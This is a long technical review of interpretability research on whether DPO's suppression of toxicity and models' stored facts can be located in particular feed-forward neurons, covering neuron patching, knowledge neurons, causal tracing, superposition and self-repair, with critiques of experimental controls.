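$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 23.9\%$$

The same calculation gives much smaller shares for two of the other models:

| Model | Original score | 256 neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's reduction | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
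| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.11% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.06% |

(An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise its share to 18.2 per cent.)

The last column shows that the selected neurons contributed at least 20 times as much as their number alone would suggest in every model, and almost 300 times as much in Mistral. So the probe finds neurons that matter more than most, but not enough of them to explain the suppression. A fixed number such as 256 is also a smaller fraction of the neurons in a large model than in a small one.

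Yang and colleagues also patched only the selected neurons with a toxic word among their top ten tokens, as judged by GPT-4o. In GPT-2, 59 such neurons accounted for 19.7 per cent of DPO's reduction, which is most of the effect of the full 256. In Mistral, 14 accounted for only 0.6 per cent. Nearly all of the 16.5 per cent in Mistral therefore came from neurons whose tokens don't look toxic. Anyone who read the tokens to weed out false matches would have discarded those neurons.

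Setting a coefficient to a constant also does more than copy DPO's change. Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of −0.1 at 19 tokens out of 20 and 3.9 at the other, so its mean is 0.1. Fixing it at 0.1 removes the spike, which probably produces the toxic word, even if DPO never lowered it. The patch may therefore overstate the neurons' share of the drop in toxicity. Fixing the same neurons at their means from the original model would show how much of the drop comes from the constant alone, but the paper reports no such control.

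The share also depends on the method, and two workshop versions of the project from 2024 gave quite different figures. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put the toxic neurons' share at 31.8 per cent by ablation, which normally means setting coefficients to zero. That removes whatever the neurons still contributed after DPO as well as what DPO took away. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* put it at 4.9 per cent by adding up each neuron's direct contribution along the probe's direction, which ignores how later layers respond. In all three methods, the selected neurons account for less than a third of the reduction.

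### Neurons that point away from the concept

Yang and colleagues examined every feed-forward neuron to find the rest. A neuron's direct push towards toxicity is $m_i\,(v_i \cdot u)$, where $u$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. The coefficient $m_i$ and the dot product can each be positive or negative, so the neurons whose push fell during DPO form four groups. The coefficients and pushes below are invented, with a dot product of 0.5 for aligned neurons and −0.5 for opposed ones. The last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons whose push fell.

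| Value vector | Original coefficient | Coefficient before and after DPO | Push before and after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with toxicity | positive | 2.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Aligned with toxicity | negative | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Opposed to toxicity | positive | 1.0 → 1.4 | −0.5 → −0.7 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Opposed to toxicity | negative | −0.10 → −0.06 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

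The original account considered only the first group. Opposed neurons matter because they increase toxicity when their coefficients are negative. For example, one value vector in layer 15 of GPT-2 promotes "harmful", "worse", "unfavorable" and "disturbing" when its sign is reversed. Moving such a neuron's negative coefficient closer to zero reduces toxicity, just as turning down an aligned neuron does.

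Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original models one after another. In GPT-2, patching the aligned neurons with positive coefficients lowered the score to 0.407. Adding the opposed neurons with negative coefficients lowered it to 0.216, almost as far as DPO did. With all four groups patched, the results were close to DPO's or better. The table also gives F1, which measures overlap with real Wikipedia text.

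| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with four groups patched | Original F1 | F1 after DPO | F1 with four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.209 |

Neither the patch nor DPO clearly does less damage to the model's language. The patch lowered F1 in every model, and by more than DPO did, but it left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled perplexity in Llama.

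The way the neurons were selected favours this result, which makes it weaker evidence that the four groups explain DPO's effect than it looks. Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose push had fallen after DPO and left out the 42 to 48 per cent whose push had risen. If training moved the push of each of 100,000 neurons up or down at random by 0.0001, the total would typically rise or fall by only about 0.03, but patching just the neurons whose push fell would lower it by about 5. Patching only those neurons can therefore produce a large reduction even if training had almost no net effect through all the neurons together.

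When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons whose push had risen, toxicity went up in all four models, to between 0.536 and 0.853. In GPT-2, which had the highest score, perplexity also rose about twentyfold, so the text was probably damaged. The increase in toxicity confirms that the direction of the shift matters and that DPO's reduction is the balance of two large opposing changes. The fair test would be to patch both groups of neurons together and compare the result with DPO, but the paper does not report this.

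The selection guarantees that the coefficients of aligned neurons dropped and those of opposed neurons rose, a pattern Yang and colleagues observe and take as a sign of how DPO works. If a value vector barely changes and its push falls, the coefficient must have dropped for an aligned neuron and risen for an opposed one.

The effects of separate groups also do not add up. In Mistral, patching the 256 most aligned neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while patching the whole group of about 70,000 aligned neurons with positive coefficients lowered it only to 0.502. Each patch changes what later layers compute, and the combined effect of many patches differs from the sum of their individual effects. The drop in toxicity attributed to a group therefore depends on which groups were patched before it.

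The labels "aligned" and "opposed" are also uninformative for most individual neurons, since any dot product above or below zero is enough to qualify. Yang and colleagues list relying on a single probe direction as a limitation, because toxicity may take several forms. When they used three directions in GPT-2, for swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7 per cent of value vectors were aligned with at least one and opposed to at least another. They take this as a reason to stay with one direction. But if the three signs were random, they would disagree in six cases out of eight, or 75 per cent of the time, so the figure is what one would expect if most neurons had no particular relation to toxicity. Their tiny pushes can still add up, but that does not make tens of thousands of GPT-2's neurons anti-toxic.

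### Small changes to half the coefficients

To avoid depending on the trained model, Yang and colleagues built an edit that uses only the probe and the original coefficients. In each group, it selects the 55 per cent of neurons that rank highest by similarity to the probe and shifts their coefficients by 1 per cent in the direction that lowers toxicity. Coefficients of aligned neurons go down, so 2.00 becomes 1.98 and −0.100 becomes −0.101. Coefficients of opposed neurons go up, so 1.00 becomes 1.01 and −0.100 becomes −0.099.

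The edit lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. These scores are lower than DPO's in three models and equal to it in Llama. Perplexity stayed close to its original value, but F1 fell in every model, from 5 per cent in GPT-2 to 13 per cent in Llama. Editing 80 per cent of the neurons instead of 55 lowered Mistral's toxicity to 0.038 and its F1 from 0.221 to 0.179. Another version replaced the probe with a direction taken from the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace". It also reduced toxicity in every model, though less than the probe-based edit with the same settings.

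If this works as described, it is good evidence that tiny shifts spread across many neurons can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. However, some results are hard to explain that way. Shifting 50 per cent of the neurons by 5 per cent each should have a much larger effect than shifting 55 per cent of them by 1 per cent, but it had a smaller one, with toxicity falling only to 0.299 in Llama and 0.264 in Mistral. When Yang and colleagues instead shifted the 80 per cent of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest coefficients by 1 per cent, toxicity fell to 0.025, the lowest score in the study.

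One possible explanation is that the edit fixes the neurons at constant values, as the patching does. The paper defines the original coefficients in its formulas as averages over all prompts and tokens. If the edit sets each neuron to its average, shifted up or down by 1 per cent, then more than half of the neurons stop responding to the text, which may have a far larger effect than the shift itself. The stable perplexity is evidence against this explanation, because freezing half of a model's neurons should raise perplexity noticeably. Running the edit with a shift of zero would show whether the explanation is right.

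### Spread out or concentrated

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about preference training. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. He copied hidden states from the Instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The middle layers had the largest effect. In a regression of this effect on how far each layer's activations had moved, only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient.

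This is weak evidence that training acts in one place. A layer's hidden state normally means the residual stream at that point, so copying it at layer 8 also copies the changes from earlier layers. Copying it at the last layer should reproduce almost all of the Instruct model's behaviour, yet Chaudhury found little effect there. This suggests that the measurement went wrong or that he copied only part of the stream. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is also negative, so the effect was smaller when that layer had moved further. Even a change confined to one layer could be spread over thousands of neurons, so the result would not contradict Yang and colleagues' main finding.

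Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that toxicity is distributed across a model. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five instruction-tuned models with one to three billion parameters processed toxic and neutral prompts. In a Qwen2.5 model, the activations differed most in feed-forward layers 1 to 5. A second, gradient-based method pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B, including attention layers in both models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an existing unlearning method worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers. Both studies concern where a model represents toxicity, which need not be where DPO suppresses it. The role of attention layers in that suppression remains unmeasured, because Yang and colleagues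 patched only feed-forward neurons.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) extends this work more directly by measuring how much each neuron's activation on toxic text changed after DPO. The changes were small and spread over many tokens and layers, but largest in the neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe and those most opposed to it. Yang and colleagues, however, had found practically no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment (0.004 or less in every model) and called the shifts largely random.

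The two findings are compatible because one concerns only the size of the shifts, while the other also takes their direction into account. If one strongly aligned neuron moves up by 0.3 and another moves down by 0.3, their average shift is zero but the average size is 0.3. Together, the findings suggest that DPO shifts the neurons related to toxicity more than others, but not consistently downward. This also fits the patching results, in which the selected neurons had an outsized effect that was only a small part of the total.

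### Compensating for a suppression and reversing it

If the selected neurons explain so little of the suppression, it may seem odd that amplifying them can bring the behaviour back. An example with invented numbers shows why it can. Suppose that training lowers a model's score for some concept by 1.0, through 100 neurons that each lose 0.01. Another neuron contributes 0.1, and training does not touch it. Multiplying its contribution by 11 raises it to 1.1, which adds exactly the missing 1.0:

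| | 100 neurons together | Untouched neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| After training | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| After amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The restored share is 100 per cent, although the amplified neuron had no part in the suppression. Copying its coefficient from the trained model into the original would change nothing, because it is the same in both. Amplification compensates for the suppression but does not reverse it, which would require returning the 100 neurons to their original values.

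So a neuron can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being responsible for its suppression, and the reverse is also possible. Amplification tests whether the neuron can push the output towards the concept when its contribution is large enough, while patching tests whether the change that training made to the neuron reduces the behaviour.

GPT-2 medium probably lies between the extremes. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity to its original level by amplification, while in the patching study the most aligned neurons accounted for about a quarter of the suppression. The two studies used different training runs and detectors, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But if both are roughly right, the amplification mostly offset changes that DPO had made elsewhere.

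For film reviews, there is no patching result to compare with the 70 per cent that Anand and Getzen restored. Yang and colleagues studied only one concept and only DPO. They expect similar groups of neurons for other two-sided concepts and other kinds of preference training, and they suggest applying their edit to sentiment, but they tested none of this. The negative neurons' share of PPO's effect is therefore unknown and could be zero.

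Compensation should also be visible in the text. In the example, the behaviour used to depend mainly on 100 neurons, each with its own key and set of words it promotes. After amplification, more than half of the score comes from a single neuron, on the inputs that activate it. A film-review model restored this way might be as negative as before on average but use a narrower vocabulary, or produce complaints where the original would not have. A sentiment score would not show the difference, but comparing the two models' word choices might.

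Patching in both directions gives a fuller answer than either experiment alone. Loos and Eberle (2026) show this for ordinary fine-tuning in *KV-Cache Patching*, using 12 trained behaviours in three models. They patched the record that attention layers keep of earlier tokens, whose "keys" and "values" are unrelated to the key and value vectors of neurons. Copying this record from a fine-tuned model into the original tests whether it is sufficient to produce the new behaviour, and copying it the other way tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on it.

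For a model trained always to answer in German, the record was both sufficient and relied upon, because the original model answered in German when given it and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped doing so without it. For a Llama model trained to reason step by step even when told not to, the record was sufficient but not relied upon, since the behaviour survived its removal. This result is less clear because the original Llama sometimes reasoned this way too. For extracting data into a fixed format, the record was mostly neither sufficient nor relied upon.

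Yang and colleagues patched in only one direction, from the trained model into the original. The reverse experiment would restore the toxic neurons' original coefficients in the trained model. If toxicity then returned, the suppression would depend on those neurons. If it returned only when the coefficients were raised far above their original values, the amplification would be compensating for suppression elsewhere in the model.

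Even patching in both directions would not show which weight changes caused the suppression. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a component can matter in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights contribute little to the change. They therefore copy a component's weights, not its activations, from a fine-tuned model into the original and run the patched model on the same input. For instruction following, they traced the change to early layers. Attention heads in the middle of the model gathered the signals from those layers and passed them on.

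The same may hold for toxic neurons. DPO barely changed their own weights, so copying those weights into the original model would have almost no effect, even where patching the coefficients lowers toxicity.

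## Whether locating a concept shows where to edit it

Anand and Getzen picked neurons whose value vectors matched a probe for negative sentiment, then scaled them. This assumes that the neurons that encode a concept are also the right ones to change. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on facts, because a fact has one correct answer, so it is easy to tell whether an edit worked. They found that editing carefully chosen neurons often works better than editing random ones, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stores the information in the edited neurons.

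### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every neuron an attribution score. If $P(z)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's coefficient is set to $z$, and $a$ is its normal coefficient, the score is

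$$\mathrm{Attr} = a\int_0^1 P'(ta)\,dt$$

They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Setting those neurons' coefficients to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their large coefficients had almost no effect.

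The 29 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The integral equals $P(a) - P(0)$, the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero, so choosing the neurons with the highest scores nearly guarantees that switching them off will lower the probability on the same prompts. The doubling result is stronger evidence because the score never uses coefficients above the normal value. A test on new text is stronger still. The neurons' mean activation was 0.485 on web sentences that had contained both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first part.

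Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from these neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, while editing the same number of random neurons never achieved this. The location mattered for this crude edit, but two thirds of the edits still failed.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one BERT neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words such as "several" and "various" less likely, which suggests that it has a general role. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which often appears next to plural nouns but isn't itself plural ("scattered rioting" is correct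 English). Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

They make a similar case against ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in one feed-forward layer. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

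Most of this critique barely weakens the film-review experiment, because a neuron that promotes negative words through mere patterns of word use can still make a review negative. A more important result is that switching off the grammar neurons changed the model's preferred answer in at most 5.2 per cent of cases, even though the probabilities shifted consistently. A neuron can therefore be linked to a concept and still rarely change the model's answer. This is less of a problem for film reviews, where a small shift can add up over the 40 or so words that the model samples.

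### Causal tracing and edit success

ROME edits a layer chosen with the help of causal tracing, a form of activation patching within a single model. Causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle" until the model no longer gives the correct answer. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of that probability returns. If restoring a layer brings most of it back, that layer presumably carries the fact.

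Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work better in the layers that tracing points to. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one by restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one of nine layers. Their main measure of success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

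$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

In layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

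ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent explained by the layer probably reflects the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, in which the layer explained only 58.5 per cent on average. This left more variation for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was also of hardly any use in the task closest to amplifying a concept, which was to increase the model's confidence in a fact it had already learned.

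Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Amplification can similarly compensate for a suppression elsewhere in the model. They did not test this hypothesis further, and they point out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

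ROME's use of tracing is defensible because its inventors chose the layer from results averaged over many facts, and that layer works well. Hase and colleagues tested the more demanding claim that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They accept that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, which is a better place to edit than other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also supports ROME's choice of component, reporting that edits to feed-forward layers succeeded more often than edits to attention and that the matrix of value vectors was the best place overall. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but dispute their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to edit it. They think this understanding has so far been too narrow because it leaves out attention.

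In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted preference-training techniques to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

Some locations are still better than others. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), replacing carefully chosen neurons with random ones made factual edits less successful, to varying degrees. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off particular attention heads removes particular capabilities. Wang and Veitch's objection applies less to that result, because switching a head off leaves nothing to optimise. An edit's success depends less on its location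 when the edit has more freedom. Tenfold scaling has very little freedom, since it cannot change the direction of a value vector. If it worked on negative-sentiment vectors and equally strong scaling of random vectors failed, that would therefore be fairly good evidence for the choice of vectors.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Geva and colleagues found that even a well-chosen neuron usually responds to several patterns. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In 1,024 dimensions, many more than 1,024 directions can be almost perpendicular. Any given text involves only a few concepts, so the overlaps normally cause little interference.

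Amplification multiplies the interference along with the concept. As an invented example, take a value vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the probe's direction and a coefficient of 1. Multiplying its contribution by ten adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 along the probe's direction. It also adds 9 × 0.954, or about 8.6, in directions that have nothing to do with the probe. Amplifying several such vectors improves the ratio if their unrelated parts point in different directions and partly cancel:

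| Vectors amplified | Added along the concept | Added in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 27 | 27 |
| 128 | 346 | 97 |

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a longer list includes vectors that match the probe less well. The amplified neuron also still responds to its other patterns. If one of them occurs in recipes, the neuron will make negative words more likely there, along with whatever else its value vector promotes.

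The features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to avoid this problem, because each should stand for only one thing. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared these features with the original neurons on a standard set of benchmarks. On some of the benchmarks, they also tested feed-forward layers with random weights. The table gives four of the measures for a middle layer of each of two models. Higher is better for all four.

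| Measure | Model | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | Gemma-2-2B | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Classifying text with a few features | Gemma-2-2B | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Separating entangled concepts | Gemma-2-2B | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
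| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.048 | 0.219 | 0.053 |
| Changing one chosen attribute | Gemma-2-2B | 0.012 | 0.002 | – |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.007 | 0.002 | – |

In the first measure, a language model describes what a neuron or feature responds to, then uses that description to predict where it will be active in new text. The third measure tests whether one can remove, say, gender from a classifier of professions without removing the profession. The last concerns edits such as changing which city the model gives as a country's capital. Neurons did better on another measure, which penalises splitting one simple concept across many features.

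The raw scores support the description "nearly as interpretable", but random weights score 0.679 on the first measure in Gemma. Neurons exceed that baseline by 0.031 and autoencoder features by 0.103, so the neurons' advantage over random weights is only about 30 per cent of the features' advantage. In Llama the figure is 59 per cent. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations for each token, the figure rose to 90 per cent or more in both models, but those ten neurons account for only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24 per cent in Llama. A neuron therefore seems fairly easy to describe when it is among the most active, and much harder otherwise. Multiplying a neuron's coefficient by ten also amplifies the weaker activations that are hard to describe.

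One of the authors also examined 50 random neurons and 50 random features from Gemma without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The two are therefore about equally hard to interpret, and it would be wrong to conclude that a typical neuron has a clear meaning. Neurons selected by a probe and checked by a person may well be easier to interpret than these random ones. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues instead that features are better than neurons for analysing factual knowledge.

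The last measure matters most for editing. Edits to neurons or features changed the intended attribute in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. So changing a neuron may not have the effect its description suggests.

### Self-repair

Later layers further complicate the choice of where to edit, because they respond to any change made before them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt, and measured how the score of the model's preferred answer changed.

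For most layers, the total effect of removal, which includes the response of later layers, was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Part of this came from another attention layer, which increased its contribution. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score, and that lowered it less once it had dropped.

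Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, confirmed that self-repair also occurs for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to a token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes later components overcorrected. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from layer normalisation alone, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector and normalisation then scales up what remains.

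Neither study amplified neurons, but the same mechanisms should work against amplification. Late layers that lower the score of a strongly favoured token would do so more strongly. Normalisation would also scale down the rest of the stream. If amplification adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to a stream of length 100, the total length becomes about 112, and every existing contribution to the scores shrinks by about 11 per cent. This happens even if later layers do not otherwise use the added vector, and it spreads the model's probability more evenly across the possible choices for every word.

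Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. When they scaled up a layer's output, to as much as twice its normal size, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The correction cancels some directions almost entirely and reinforces others. They suggest that this may be why steering a model often requires extreme amplification.

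They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, and they did not test whether the correction also applies to single neurons. If it does, GPT-2 corrects for the tenfold scaling of a few vectors less than most newer models would, and the film-review result may not carry over to those models.

Self-repair also makes the patching results for toxic language harder to interpret. If an intervention changes the output only a little, the neuron it targeted may still be important, because the rest of the model may have compensated for its loss. The shares that Yang and colleagues report are less prone to this error than the raw changes, because they compare the effect of patching with the effect of DPO, and later layers could respond to both.

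### Checks on a chosen location

A comparison with random neurons is fair only if the intervention is equally strong in both cases. Multiplying a neuron's coefficient $m$ by $c$ adds a vector of length $(c-1)\,|m|\,|v|$ to the residual stream. Suppose a selected neuron typically has a coefficient of 0.5 and a value vector of length 3. Multiplying the coefficient by ten adds a vector of length 13.5. For a random neuron with a coefficient of −0.05 and a value vector of length 2, the same factor adds a vector of length only 0.9. If the random neuron has no effect on sentiment, that may be because the added vector was much shorter. Researchers should therefore choose random neurons whose contributions are as large as those of the selected ones, or scale each neuron by a different factor so that the added vectors are equally long.

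Another control keeps the selected neurons but replaces each one's extra contribution with a random vector of the same length. The disturbance then affects the same words with the same strength and differs only in direction. If sentiment falls just as far, the direction the probe identified did not matter.

The prompts used for testing should differ from those used to choose the neurons. This matters for Dai and colleagues' attribution score, which selects neurons by almost the same effect that the suppression test then measures. It matters less for Anand and Getzen's method, because a probe trained on existing reviews does not select neurons by their effect on generated text. They would still need new prompts if they had tried several scaling factors or list lengths and kept the best. Niu and colleagues' toothache example is a reason to vary the wording too, for instance by using reviews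 that begin in an unusual way.

Finally, the edited model should be given texts that have nothing to do with films to continue, to check for side effects. In their study of facts, Hase and colleagues measured side effects with a score that is 1 if answers about similar subjects do not change. For the film-review model, one could compare perplexity and sentiment on news reports or recipes before and after scaling. If recipes turn negative too, the vectors affect more than opinions about films.

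Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole types of fact from BERT by setting 20 value vectors to zero for each type, and the side effects on other facts varied widely. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 107 per cent on the targeted facts and 1.1 per cent on other facts. For places of work, it rose by 141 per cent and 10.1 per cent respectively.
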